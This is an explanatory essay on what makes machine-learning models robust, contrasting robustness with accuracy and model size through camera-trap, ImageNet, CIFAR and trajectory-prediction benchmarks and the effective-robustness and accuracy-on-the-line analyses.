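# What makes a model robust: parameter count, generalisation, and the difference between robustness and accuracy

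## What robustness means and why accuracy does not settle it

Robustness in machine learning is how well a model keeps working when conditions change. A model that sorts photographs, reads X-rays or answers questions may do well on data like its training data and badly on anything else. The change may happen in ordinary use, such as a switch to a new camera or a new hospital, or someone may design it to make the model fail. People who want to rely on a model need to know beforehand how robust it is. Its size and its score on a standard test are easy to check, but how well either predicts robustness depends partly on what "robust" means.

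Robustness has several meanings. A literature review, *A.I. Robustness* (2022), found that different branches of machine learning approach it differently. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, note that the term is missing from the indexes of three of the field's most influential textbooks. On their account, a claim of robustness is incomplete unless it specifies what should stay stable, how much it may still vary, what else changes, and how far that change may go.

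### What a test score promises

Biologists monitor wildlife with camera traps, which are fixed cameras that take a picture when triggered by heat or movement. Hundreds of these cameras produce more pictures than people can easily sort, so biologists use a classifier, a model that names the species in a photograph. They would like to train it on pictures from a few pilot locations and then use it everywhere. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) presents camera traps as a clean way to study how models perform in new surroundings, because the cameras never move and no photographer chooses the shot.

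Such a classifier is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The number of parameters is the model's parameter count, or size. Training uses a set of photographs that people have labelled, the training set. A program adjusts the parameters little by little until the function's outputs agree with the labels. Accuracy is the share of photographs the model gets right. Accuracy on the training set is weak evidence of learning, because a model with enough parameters can store the answers. Practitioners therefore set aside some of the labelled photographs at random before training and measure accuracy on this held-out test set. (They often set aside another portion, the validation set, for choosing between versions of the model, so that the test set stays untouched until the end.) Generalisation means doing well on examples that were not in the training set.

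The random split makes the score trustworthy but also limits what it covers. Because the photographs were assigned at random, the training and test sets come from the same distribution, meaning that each kind of picture has the same probability of appearing in either. The test photographs are therefore a fair sample of what these cameras produce, and with enough of them, the measured accuracy must be close to the accuracy on future pictures from the same cameras. This reasoning does not extend to a camera in the next valley. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, describe a standard test as providing a narrow, in-distribution guarantee. In-distribution (ID) accuracy is measured on held-out data from the same source as the training data, while out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is measured on data from a different source.

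Classical theory does link the two, though loosely. As Miller and colleagues set it out, the gap between ID and OOD accuracy can be no larger than a distance between the two distributions:

|accuracy on *D* − accuracy on *D′*| ≤ *d*(*D*, *D′*)

A common choice for *d* is the total variation distance, which ranges from 0 to 1. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources assign to the same set of possible examples. If two cameras never produce the same picture, the distance is 1, and any OOD accuracy satisfies the inequality.

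One reason accuracy might be poor at new cameras is that many different rules can fit the same data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) illustrates this with small pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, the moons are always at the top left or bottom right, and the moons are smaller. A model could separate them by shape, by counting white pixels, or by position. Each rule gives the right answer on the training set and on any test set with the same layout, so only testing on pictures that break the pattern can show which rule the model uses.

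Camera-trap pictures often contain spurious cues, which are features that go with the right answer in the training data but do not determine it. Suppose one camera beside a stream supplies most of the raccoon pictures. The stream is then a spurious cue, and a classifier that relies on it will do well on held-out pictures from that camera.

How the experimenter splits the data therefore determines what the test measures. *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019) notes that most earlier attempts at automatic labelling used the same camera locations for training and testing. The iWildCam competitions split by camera instead, so that no picture from a test camera appears in training. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with realistic shifts, includes an adapted version of the 2020 competition dataset, with 182 species and 323 cameras. It provides one test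 set from the training cameras and another from different cameras, so a researcher can measure ID and OOD performance on the same model.

Overfitting and specialisation are easy to confuse. A model overfits when it fits the peculiarities of individual training examples, so its accuracy drops even on held-out pictures from the same cameras. A model is specialised to one type of data when it does well on held-out pictures of that type and poorly on others. An ordinary test detects overfitting but not specialisation. The terms are not always used this way. *The iWildCam 2021 Competition Dataset* (2021) refers to "overfitting to one set of backgrounds", which is specialisation as defined here.

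### Four measurements under one name

Suppose the biologists now install their new cameras. The word "robustness" can refer to at least four different questions about the classifier, each with its own measurement.

**Accuracy under natural shift.** A distribution shift is a change between the training data and the test data. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) calls a shift natural when the test images are unmodified. Animal photos from cameras that were not used for the training data are a clear example. Koh and colleagues list differences between cameras in illumination, colour, camera angle, background, vegetation and how often each animal appears.

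A survey by Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, classifies shifts by which part of the data distribution changes. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and label does not, as when the same deer appear against snow. In label shift, the proportions of the species change, but each species looks the same as before. In concept shift, the correct label changes, as when zoologists divide one species into two. A new camera typically changes both the scenery and the species proportions, which makes it hard to attribute a failure to either.

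The measure here is OOD accuracy, usually averaged over the new pictures. An average can hide poor results on a subgroup, so some studies report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst. For the camera-trap pictures, Koh and colleagues chose a score that gives extra weight to rare species because they considered these the most important for conservation.

**Accuracy under synthetic corruption.** A synthetic shift is made by modifying existing examples. The experimenter uses a program to alter existing test photographs, adding fog, snow, blur or the speckle that a sensor produces in poor light. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines corruption robustness as the average, over corruptions *c*, of the probability of a correct answer, P[*f*(*c*(*x*)) = *y*], where *f* is the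 classifier, *x* a photograph and *y* its true label.

Adding fog to an existing photo leaves the animal, the pose and the label unchanged, so any loss of accuracy comes from the fog. But the test is less realistic, because a real foggy valley also has different trees, animals and light, and nobody can specify exactly how it differs from the old site.

**Resistance to adversarial perturbation.** An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, deliberately chosen to make the model err. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) drew attention to hardly perceptible changes of this kind in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, and Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) described them in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* as "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations". Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*,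 give the example of two pictures of a panda that look identical to a person, although the network labels only one correctly. For the biologists, the adversary might be a poacher with access to the image files who alters a picture of a rhinoceros so that the model labels it a bush.

Measuring resistance to an adversary requires a limit on how much the adversary may change the input. In a common setting for small colour images, each colour value of each pixel may change by at most 8/255, or eight steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines robust accuracy as the share of examples that the model classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation. Computing this exactly is intractable for networks of realistic size, so testers run an attack, a program that searches for a damaging perturbation, and count the images that the model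 still classifies correctly. The result is an upper bound on robust accuracy because a better attack might cause more errors, and a weak attack can make a fragile model look robust. In practice, "robust accuracy" therefore means accuracy under the worst perturbations that a particular attack found within the stated limit. Some studies instead report the attack success rate, the share of attacked examples on which the attack achieves its aim.

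Corruption tests and adversarial tests both alter pixels, but they measure very different things. A corruption test applies changes, such as fog, that don't depend on the classifier, and averages the score over many kinds of change. In an adversarial test, an attacker tailors the change to a particular classifier and photograph, and the classifier fails on that photograph if even one attempt fools it.

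For models that take instructions in words, robustness can mean giving the same answer when a question is reworded. *Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization* (2024) tried language models, including ChatGPT, as part of a system for labelling camera trap pictures. One biologist might ask such a model "Which species is this?" and another "Name the animal in the photograph", and both would expect the same reply. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, treats this as the same formal idea as resistance to perturbation. A behaviour is robust at an input if the model shows it on all relevantly similar inputs, and for a language model "relevantly similar" can mean synonymous.

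The measurement is output consistency, the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer under every wording or setting tried. It does not depend on the true label, so a model that returns "deer" for every photograph, whatever the wording, is perfectly consistent. Hendrycks and Dietterich define a counterpart for images, the probability that a prediction stays the same when the picture changes slightly. This also compares the model's predictions only with each other.

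These definitions allow a model to have some of the four properties without the others. For example, the classifier that recognises raccoons by their stream might still work on heavily blurred images but fail on images from a camera with no stream in view.

### Why size and accuracy are hard to tell apart

Researchers also disagree about whether a robust model has to perform well. The survey *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023) defines robustness as consistency between training and test performance, and accepts that a model that does very badly on both still counts as robust. Freiesleben and Grote also define robustness as relative stability, but they regard ID generalisation as necessary for it, though not sufficient. Their definition seems more useful for choosing a classifier, since one with a steady accuracy of 10% is no help in practice. Still, the survey's definition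 separates how much performance a model loses when conditions change from how good it was to begin with, which OOD accuracy alone does not do.

The distinction matters for the main explanations of what makes a model robust. One is that bigger models are more robust. A version of this view appears in the subtitle of *The Price of Robustness*, a mainly theoretical paper by von Berg, Kutyniok and colleagues (2026): "Stable Classifiers Need Overparameterization", meaning more parameters than fitting the training data requires. Another is that models which generalise better on familiar data are more robust, so ID accuracy is the measure to watch. A third is that robustness depends on the training data or the training method. On this view, a classifier is robust because its training images came from varied cameras, or because it had adversarial training, in which a model trains on perturbed inputs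 to learn to resist them. Heavy fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on one task or dataset, might then reduce robustness by specialising the model.

The first two candidates are easy to confuse because larger models are usually also more accurate. For example, a small classifier might get 80% right at the old cameras and 60% at the new ones, while a large classifier gets 90% and 70%. The large classifier is clearly the better choice, but these results don't show that its size made it robust. Both classifiers lost 20 points in the move, so the large one may be ahead at the new cameras only because it was ahead at the old ones.

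To separate the effect of size from that of accuracy, we could train another small classifier until it also reaches 90% at the old cameras. If it then gets 70% at the new ones, size has added nothing beyond the accuracy that came with it. If it gets only 62%, accuracy at the old cameras does not explain the large model's advantage, so size or some other difference between the two models must. Taori and colleagues call accuracy on the standard test a confounder for this reason. Their measure of effective robustness corrects for it by taking a model's OOD accuracy and subtracting the OOD accuracy expected of ordinary models with the same ID accuracy.

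Whether bigger models are more robust can depend on what "robust" means. If size raises ID accuracy and ID accuracy raises OOD accuracy, then a larger model does identify more animals correctly at the new cameras. But a well-trained smaller model could also improve its OOD accuracy by raising its ID accuracy, so the larger model may not be more robust in the sense of doing better at the new cameras than its ID accuracy predicts.

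Accuracy also affects the other measurements. Robust accuracy cannot exceed ordinary accuracy on the same photographs, because leaving the photograph unchanged is one of the permitted perturbations, so a more accurate model has a higher maximum score. Output consistency is not limited in this way, but when a question has only one right answer, a model that answers correctly under every wording is also consistent. A larger model could therefore score higher on either measure merely because it is more accurate.

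Developers also tend to train their largest models on more data and for longer, and the extra pictures may come from more places. If a large classifier was trained on pictures from a thousand cameras and a small one on pictures from fifty, the large one may be more robust because of its data rather than its size, even if the two are equally accurate at the old cameras. To test the effect of parameter count, an experimenter has to hold the data and training method fixed and vary only the size.

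## How benchmarks separate robustness from accuracy

To show that a model does better on new data than its ID accuracy predicts, a benchmark needs the predicted accuracy for comparison. In 2020 Taori and colleagues proposed a way to get it, working with classifiers for ImageNet. ImageNet is a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes that researchers have used to compare image models for over a decade. The method has two measures, effective robustness and relative robustness, and many later studies of natural shift use one or both.

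### Two models and two rankings

Taori and colleagues start with two hypothetical models. Model A gets 80% right on the standard test set and 75% on the shifted one, while Model B gets 90% and 76%. B is one point ahead in accuracy on the shifted set, but A is well ahead if the models are ranked by how little accuracy they lose, since it loses 5 points and B loses 14.

Judged by the drop in accuracy, model A is more robust than model B, because B leads by 10 points on the standard test but only slightly on the shifted one. But the drop is not a safe measure either. Ordinary models at 80% standard accuracy may typically lose more or less than those at 90%, so a model's drop is hard to interpret without knowing what is typical at its level of accuracy.

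### Fitting the baseline

The first step is to run many ordinary models on both test sets. These are models trained only on the standard training set, without any technique meant to make them robust. Each model gives one point on a graph, with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical.

The second step is to rescale both accuracies with the logit function, logit(*a*) = ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)). An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 1.39, 90% becomes 2.20 and 99% becomes 4.60. The scale stretches the two ends, so going from 98% to 99%, which halves the errors, counts for much more than going from 50% to 51%.

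On this scale the points for ordinary models lie close to a straight line, for reasons that the next section discusses. The third step is to fit that line and convert it back into accuracies. The result is the baseline β, the OOD accuracy expected of an ordinary model with ID accuracy *x*:

β(*x*) = expit(*w* · logit(*x*) + *b*)

Here *w* and *b* are the slope and intercept of the line, and expit is the inverse of the logit. Effective robustness, written ρ, is the distance between a model *f* and this baseline:

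ρ(*f*) = acc₂(*f*) − β(acc₁(*f*))

where acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test set and acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one. An ordinary model has a ρ of about zero.

The made-up pair has no baseline, so this illustration uses a real one. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) fits a line between ImageNet and a newer test set, ImageNetV2, with *w* = 0.9225 and *b* = −0.4896. For model A, logit(0.80) is 1.386, so the line gives 0.9225 × 1.386 − 0.4896 = 0.789, which expit converts to 68.8%.

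| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the standard test | 80% | 90% |
| Accuracy on the shifted test | 75% | 76% |
| Drop | 5 points | 14 points |
| Expected accuracy on the shifted test (illustrative β) | 68.8% | 82.3% |
| Effective robustness ρ | +6.2 points | −6.3 points |

Here A is more robust by both ρ and the drop, but the two measures can give different results. On this baseline, an ordinary model at 80% loses 11.2 points and one at 90% loses 7.7. If two models starting at 80% and 90% each lost 9 points, their drops would be equal, but the first would have a ρ of +2.2 and the second a ρ of −1.3.

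### Why ρ needs a companion

A developer can raise ρ by making a model worse. Suppose retraining an ordinary model in some new way lowers its accuracy from 80% to 60% on the standard test and from 68.8% to 55% on the shifted test. The baseline for a model with 60% standard accuracy is 47.1% on the shifted test, so the retrained model has a ρ of almost +8 percentage points.

Relative robustness, written τ, catches this. It compares the altered model *f′* with the model *f* that it came from, on the shifted test only:

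τ(*f′*) = acc₂(*f′*) − acc₂(*f*)

In the example, τ is −13.8 points. On its own, τ has the opposite weakness, because anything that raises overall accuracy, such as longer training, usually raises τ too. Taori and colleagues therefore count an intervention as useful only if both ρ and τ are positive. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) applies the same rule to models trained on few labelled examples, and finds that interventions often fail one of the two conditions.

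### The 2020 testbed

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. They fitted the baselines to 78 ordinary models, from AlexNet, an early deep network, to the much more accurate EfficientNets. Most of the remaining models used a robustness intervention, such as adversarial training, or extra training data.

Their main example of a natural shift was ImageNetV2, a test set that Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by repeating ImageNet's original collection procedure as closely as they could. They collected photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period, and paid online workers to pick out the ones that showed each class. Although Recht and colleagues were trying to avoid a shift, the models they tested lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on the new images, while the order of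 the models hardly changed.

The size of that loss depends heavily on how many workers had to have picked an image for it to be included. Recht and colleagues varied only this requirement across three versions of the test set, all made from the same pool of correctly labelled pictures. Average accuracy fell by 11.8 points in the version closest to the original, fell by 3.2 in a stricter one, and rose by 2.1 in the version with the most frequently picked images. The results for all three versions lay close to a line. This is a good reason to use ρ rather than the raw drop, since a harder selection of images lowers the baseline accuracy along with the models' accuracy.

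The testbed has seven natural shifts, including two sets of video frames, each used in two ways. The r² in the table is the share of the variation in rescaled OOD accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Shifted test | What it contains | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs collected by the original procedure | One line, r² = 1.00 |
| ObjectNet | Objects in a variety of scenes, 113 classes shared with ImageNet | One line, r² = 0.95 |
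| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, single frames | 1,109 video frames, 30 broad classes | One line, r² = 0.95 |
| YTBB-Robust, single frames | 2,530 frames from YouTube videos, 24 broad classes | One line, r² = 0.83 |
| The two video sets, worst nearby frame | Groups of neighbouring frames that look alike to people | One line for each set |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a particular network got wrong | Two lines that meet at an angle |

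Taori and colleagues put the looser fit on YTBB-Robust down to classes that match ImageNet's poorly, and perhaps to the small number of images.

On ImageNetV2, ID accuracy alone predicts almost all of the variation in the ordinary models' OOD accuracy, even though the models differ widely in architecture and parameter count. The ResNets, which come in several depths, show the same pattern. From the 18-layer version to the 152-layer version, ImageNet accuracy rises from 69.8% to 78.3%, while ρ shows no trend (0.5, 0.1, −0.8, 0.0 and 0.3). The bigger networks therefore improve on ImageNetV2 by about as much as their ImageNet accuracy predicts.

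Among models more accurate than a ResNet-50, the main ones with a clearly positive ρ were trained on far more data than ImageNet provides. On ImageNetV2, ρ was 2.1 points for a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 classes, 1.6 for the best of several networks trained on a billion Instagram images, and 1.1 for EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent), which learned from 300 million images collected by Google. But a ResNet-101 trained on the same 300 million images had a ρ of −0.23, so the amount of data alone does not explain the gains.

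These gains are small. EfficientNet-L2's ρ of 1.1 means that it lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, where an ordinary model would have lost 8.6. Recht and colleagues put the 95% margin of error for accuracy on 10,000 images at up to one point, which is almost as large as the 1.1-point gain.

The ResNet-152 with the highest of these values also shows why τ is needed. Its ImageNet accuracy was 76.2%, about 2 points below that of an ordinary ResNet-152. On the line that Andreassen and colleagues fitted, that gap corresponds to about 2.5 points of expected accuracy on ImageNetV2, and the advantage in ρ makes up only 1.8 of them. The ordinary network therefore probably classifies slightly more of the ImageNetV2 pictures correctly.

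Taori and colleagues also trained ResNet-50s on less data, cutting the images per class by factors from 2 to 32 and, separately, the number of classes from 1,000 to 500, 250 and 125. Accuracy fell, but ρ on ImageNetV2 did not change. More images of the same kind seem to move a model along the line, and moving it above the line seems to require a different kind of data. But these experiments only covered training sets no larger than ImageNet.

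**Adversarial training and video frames.** The video tests measure whether a model still labels images correctly after tiny natural changes. The tester takes one frame, adds up to 20 neighbouring frames that look the same to a person, and counts the model as wrong if it mislabels any of them. This is stricter than requiring consistent outputs, because every label must also be correct. Adversarially trained models did well on ρ, averaging 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust.

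The adversarially trained ResNet-50s, which can be compared with a standard version, had an average τ of −8.5 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and −0.7 on YTBB-Robust. The standard ResNet-50 lost more accuracy between the single frame and the worst frame, but it still got more of the worst frames right because adversarial training had lowered the other networks' ordinary accuracy so much. One of the adversarially trained ResNet-50s scores 57.9% on ImageNet, compared with 76.1% for the standard one.

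One adversarially trained network did pass both tests on ImageNet-R, a dataset of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Its ρ was 22.7 points and its τ was 5.7. Whether an intervention improves robustness can therefore depend on which natural shift the tester picks, even when the measure stays the same.

### Synthetic tests as a stand-in for natural ones

Natural test sets are expensive to collect, while a program can quickly add fog or noise to existing images, so it would be useful if robustness to synthetic changes predicted robustness to natural ones. Taori and colleagues tested this by computing ρ for each non-standard model on both kinds of test and correlating the results. The correlation with ImageNetV2 was 0.24 for average corruption accuracy and −0.05 for adversarial attacks.

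Individual models can have a high ρ on the corruption benchmark and a ρ near zero on ImageNetV2. A ResNet-50 trained on four of the corruptions (noise, contrast changes, motion blur and JPEG compression) had a ρ of 13.3 points on the corruption benchmark and 0.05 on ImageNetV2. For another ResNet-50, trained with two methods of distorting images called DeepAugment and AugMix, the corresponding values were 14.2 and −0.08.

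According to Taori and colleagues, an earlier study by Gu and others reported correlations near 0.95 between accuracy on colour corruptions and robustness on video frames. In the testbed, such correlations ranged from about 0.1 to 0.5. One likely reason for the difference is that the earlier analysis did not fully control for ordinary accuracy, which raises both scores. A model trained on pictures with altered colour saturation lost only 1 point when the tester changed the saturation, while a standard model lost 12. But on the video test, the specially trained model lost 18 points, almost as many as the standard model's 19.

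*Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022) finds that error on corrupted or adversarial images correlates strongly with error under natural shift, but adds no significant information after adjusting for in-distribution error. Error on another real out-of-distribution dataset predicts error under natural shift better than any of these.

There are exceptions that seem too large to dismiss. Average corruption robustness had a correlation of 0.61 with ρ on the single frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust. On YTBB-Robust, training a ResNet-50 on JPEG-compressed images gave a ρ of 5.4 and a τ of 6.3. Compression and blur may be part of what makes video frames different from photographs, in which case the synthetic change resembles the natural one. The evidence is against using an average over many corruptions as a general robustness score, but a well-chosen corruption could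 still help with a particular shift.

### The bend in the ImageNet-A curve

ImageNet-A is the only natural shift in the testbed where a single line does not fit the results, because of how its pictures were chosen. To collect unaltered photographs that fool classifiers, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019, *Natural Adversarial Examples*) downloaded large numbers of pictures for 200 ImageNet classes and discarded every one that their ResNet-50 classifiers got right. For dragonflies, they started with 81,413 pictures and had 8,925 left after this filter. They cut those to 1,452 to vary the mistakes, then picked 80 by hand. The full set has 7,500 pictures. They estimated that people get about 90% of them right. DenseNet-121, which was not used in the filtering, got about 2%.

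Taori and colleagues plotted ImageNet-A accuracy against ImageNet accuracy and found a line that bends at the accuracy of a ResNet-50. Models below that level scored close to chance, which is 0.5% with 200 classes. Above it, each additional percentage point on ImageNet came with at least 8 more on ImageNet-A.

The filter explains this shape. It removed the pictures a ResNet-50 could recognise, and weaker networks tend to miss the same pictures and others too, so they get almost nothing right. Stronger networks can recognise some of the pictures the ResNet-50 missed, and their scores climb fast because the test consists entirely of such pictures. The same thing happened with Swag, a filtered test of common-sense reasoning about text. When Swag came out, the best model scored 59% and a human expert scored 85%. Two months later, a new language model, BERT, scored 86%.

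A low score on a filtered test therefore partly reflects the model's similarity to the one used for filtering. The steep climb above the bend could also be mistaken for a sudden gain in robustness, but the filter would produce that climb even without one. Taori and colleagues used a separate line on each side of the bend as the baseline, and robustness interventions made little difference relative to it.

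### Weak points of the method

Andreassen and colleagues fitted the ImageNet line on three scales. R² was 0.984 with raw accuracies, 0.995 with the probit (a similar rescaling based on the bell curve) and 0.996 with the logit. All three fit well, but they differ at the ends, where the most interesting models are. The raw line that Recht and colleagues report for ImageNetV2 is 1.11 times the ImageNet accuracy minus 20.2 points, which gives a negative accuracy for any model below 18%. For EfficientNet-L2, at 88.3%, it gives 77.8%, so that model's ρ would be about 3 points, compared with 1.1 from the logit baseline. The logit seems the better choice, but any ρ may be unreliable for a model far outside the range of the models used to fit the line.

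ρ measures a model's distance from a set of reference models that the tester considers ordinary. If most developers adopt a technique that works, a new baseline that includes their models will move up, and the technique will no longer show any effective robustness. The comparison also assumes that all the models share a training distribution. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) found that when they do not, a different choice of ID test set can reverse the conclusion. This is a problem for the later section on training data.

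One peer reviewer of the paper by Taori and colleagues asked what a tester should do if the line does not fit some future dataset, and whether a bent line should replace it. The same reviewer pointed out that τ needs a starting model, and that the paper does not specify one when the intervention is a new architecture. Another reviewer thought the log-linear fit was a reasonable default, and that a dataset where it fails would be interesting for that reason. That seems right, but someone has to look at the plot before trusting a number based on the fit.

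A model can have a high ρ and still be useless. The testbed includes a ResNet-50 trained on out-of-focus pictures that gets 31.9% on ImageNet. Its ρ on ImageNetV2 is 1.3 points, so a table that lists only ρ would rank it above EfficientNet-L2, the most accurate model in the testbed, which has a ρ of 1.1 and gets 88.3% on ImageNet. On the line from Andreassen and colleagues, the blur-trained network would get about 25% of the ImageNetV2 pictures right and a standard ResNet-50 about 64%, which gives a τ of roughly −39.

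### Scoring quality and stability separately

Many benchmarks have too few models to fit a baseline, so they report the drop in accuracy instead. This makes weak models look more robust, because they have less accuracy to lose. Recht and colleagues tested an older type of classifier, built on image features called Fisher vectors, whose accuracy fell from 35.1% on ImageNet to 24.1% on ImageNetV2. Their most accurate network fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The drops are nearly equal, at 11.0 and 10.7 points, but the older classifier lost almost a third of its original accuracy and the network lost about an eighth.

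In robotics, *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tests 17 programs that control a robot arm, first on familiar tasks and then with changes such as moved objects or a different camera. It lists each program's starting score, new score and the difference between them side by side. When the changes were in place from the start, π0 had the smallest drop, 25.1 points, but it had succeeded on only 63.8% of the familiar tasks and managed 38.6% of the changed ones. MolmoAct2 dropped slightly more, by 26.0 points, yet succeeded on 71.2% of the changed tasks. A high starting score did not guarantee a high score after the changes either, as FastWAM fell from 97.8% to 55.9%.

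*CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral et al., 2026) scores robustness and accuracy separately. The benchmark tests programs that predict where a vehicle will go next, which self-driving cars need in order to plan. It splits about 45,000 recorded traffic scenes in four ways. Three of the splits each hold out one unusual kind of scene for testing: scenes crowded with irrelevant road users, scenes with a high safety risk, or scenes with a distinct road layout. The fourth split is random and serves as a comparison with no shift between training and test data.

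Both scores divide a reference error by the model's error, so that higher is better. For quality, the reference is a naive predictor that sees only the vehicle's own past path, without the map or other traffic. For stability, it is the same type of model trained and tested on the random split. The benchmark computes this ratio on familiar scenes and on held-out scenes, takes the geometric mean of the two, and averages over five error measures. Averaging the published scores over the three shifts gives these values:

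| Model | Parameters | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive predictor | 0.6 million | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| AutoBot | 1.5 million | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| SceneTransformer | 7.6 million | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Wayformer | 15.1 million | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| MTR | 27.2 million | 2.24 | 0.99 |

Navarro and colleagues describe the robustness and accuracy rankings as nearly inverse, a pattern that a single combined score would have hidden. The naive predictor is the most stable but the least accurate, and the two most accurate predictors are the least stable.

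The stability score has a flaw, however. It includes performance on familiar scenes, so if a split makes those scenes easier, they can offset losses on the held-out ones. On the safety-risk split, Wayformer's error in predicting a vehicle's final position was 2.11 metres on familiar scenes and 2.36 on held-out ones, more than 11% higher. Its stability score was still 1.03, nominally better than with no shift, partly because its error on the familiar scenes was lower than the 2.31 metres it had on the random split.

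The naive predictor ranked first for a similar reason. It scored 1.19 on the road-layout split, whose scenes were evidently easier for it. Its position errors there were about 8 metres on both familiar and held-out scenes, compared with more than 10.5 metres on the random split. It scored 0.95 on each of the other two splits, below MTR.

Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of reference also matters. A simple rule, such as assuming that every vehicle keeps its current speed, is easy to interpret but so weak that every real model looks good by comparison. A trained reference gives a more informative comparison, but the resulting number is harder to interpret.

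Quality measures how good a model is, and stability measures how well it maintains its performance. Neither replaces ρ, because neither compares the model's held-out performance with that of ordinary models that have the same familiar performance. The table also isn't enough to determine whether size matters. Among the four stronger models, the largest is the most stable and the smallest is the least stable, but they also differ in design, and the benchmark trained each only once per split.

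## When accuracy on familiar data predicts accuracy on new data

To separate the effects of size and accuracy, researchers need many models that differ in one respect at a time. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models for *Accuracy on the Line* and ran about 100,000 tests, some of them on versions saved during training. For each pair of datasets, they trained models on the first and plotted OOD accuracy on the second against ID accuracy on the first, as Taori and colleagues had done for ImageNet.

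### One line for many kinds of model

The models ranged from nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the labels of the most similar training pictures, to the best deep networks of the time. Miller and colleagues rescaled both accuracies with the probit, which is similar to the logit. The probit of an accuracy is the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2.

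On many pairs of datasets, all the models lay close to one straight line. R² in the table again measures how well the line fits.

| Training data | New data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) | CIFAR-10.2, a later re-creation of the dataset | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes with pictures from ImageNet | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test pictures with added fog | 0.990 | 790 |
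| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Satellite images from 2016 to 2018, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Computer-rendered objects | The same objects with other lighting and textures | 0.975 | 39 |
| Camera-trap pictures, after pretraining on ImageNet | Pictures from other cameras | 0.881 | 66 |
| Camera-trap pictures only | Pictures from other cameras | 0.536 | 63 |

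The lines differ from the diagonal, where a model would be equally accurate on both datasets. Models often lose a lot of accuracy on the new data, but their in-distribution (ID) accuracy predicts how much. The classical inequality between the two accuracies cannot explain this, because it only limits how far apart they can be.

Miller and colleagues then tested which changes move a model along the line and which move it off. Using CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2, they varied model size and other settings, tested networks after every pass through the training data, and trained on random subsets of 1% to 80% of the images. In each case the models stayed on the original line, with an R² of 0.99. They found the same on four other pairs of datasets, including the satellite images.

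At least for these shifts, model size therefore adds nothing to effective robustness. If a smaller model matches a larger one's ID accuracy by training longer or on more pictures from the same source, it also gets about as many of the new pictures right.

The camera-trap results fit this account less well. Among models trained only on camera-trap pictures, the line explains about half of the variation, and models pretrained on ImageNet follow a different line. For the satellite images, pretraining raised accuracy on both tests but did not change the line. Miller and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the many viewpoints in ImageNet could help with a new camera angle but not with satellite images, which are all taken from overhead.

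### Where a straight line can come from

Miller and colleagues also show how a line can arise in a simple model. Suppose a picture is a list of *d* numbers, *x*, and there are only two species. The average deer picture is *μ*, the average raccoon picture is −*μ*, and individual pictures vary around their species' average with standard deviation *σ* in every direction.

A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and answers "deer" if the total is positive. If *θ* is the list of weights and ‖*θ*‖ its length, the totals for deer pictures follow a bell curve with average *θ*·*μ* and spread *σ*‖*θ*‖. The share above zero is the classifier's accuracy:

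acc = Φ(*θ*·*μ* / (*σ*‖*θ*‖))

Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *z*, so the ratio in brackets is the probit of the accuracy. The result is the same for raccoons by symmetry.

Now suppose that a new camera multiplies the signal *μ* by *α* and the spread *σ* by *γ*. The ratio for every classifier is then multiplied by *α*/*γ*:

Φ⁻¹(acc′) = (*α*/*γ*) · Φ⁻¹(acc)

A linear classifier's weights affect its accuracy on new data only through its accuracy on familiar data, so all linear classifiers fall on the same line, however the developer trained them.

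If the signal stays the same and the noise grows by a quarter, the slope is 1/1.25 = 0.8. A classifier with 97.7% accuracy has a probit of 2, which falls to 1.6, or 94.5% accuracy. A classifier with 84.1% accuracy has a probit of 1, which falls to 0.8, or 78.8% accuracy. The first loses 3.2 points and the second 5.3, even though the shift multiplies both probits by the same factor.

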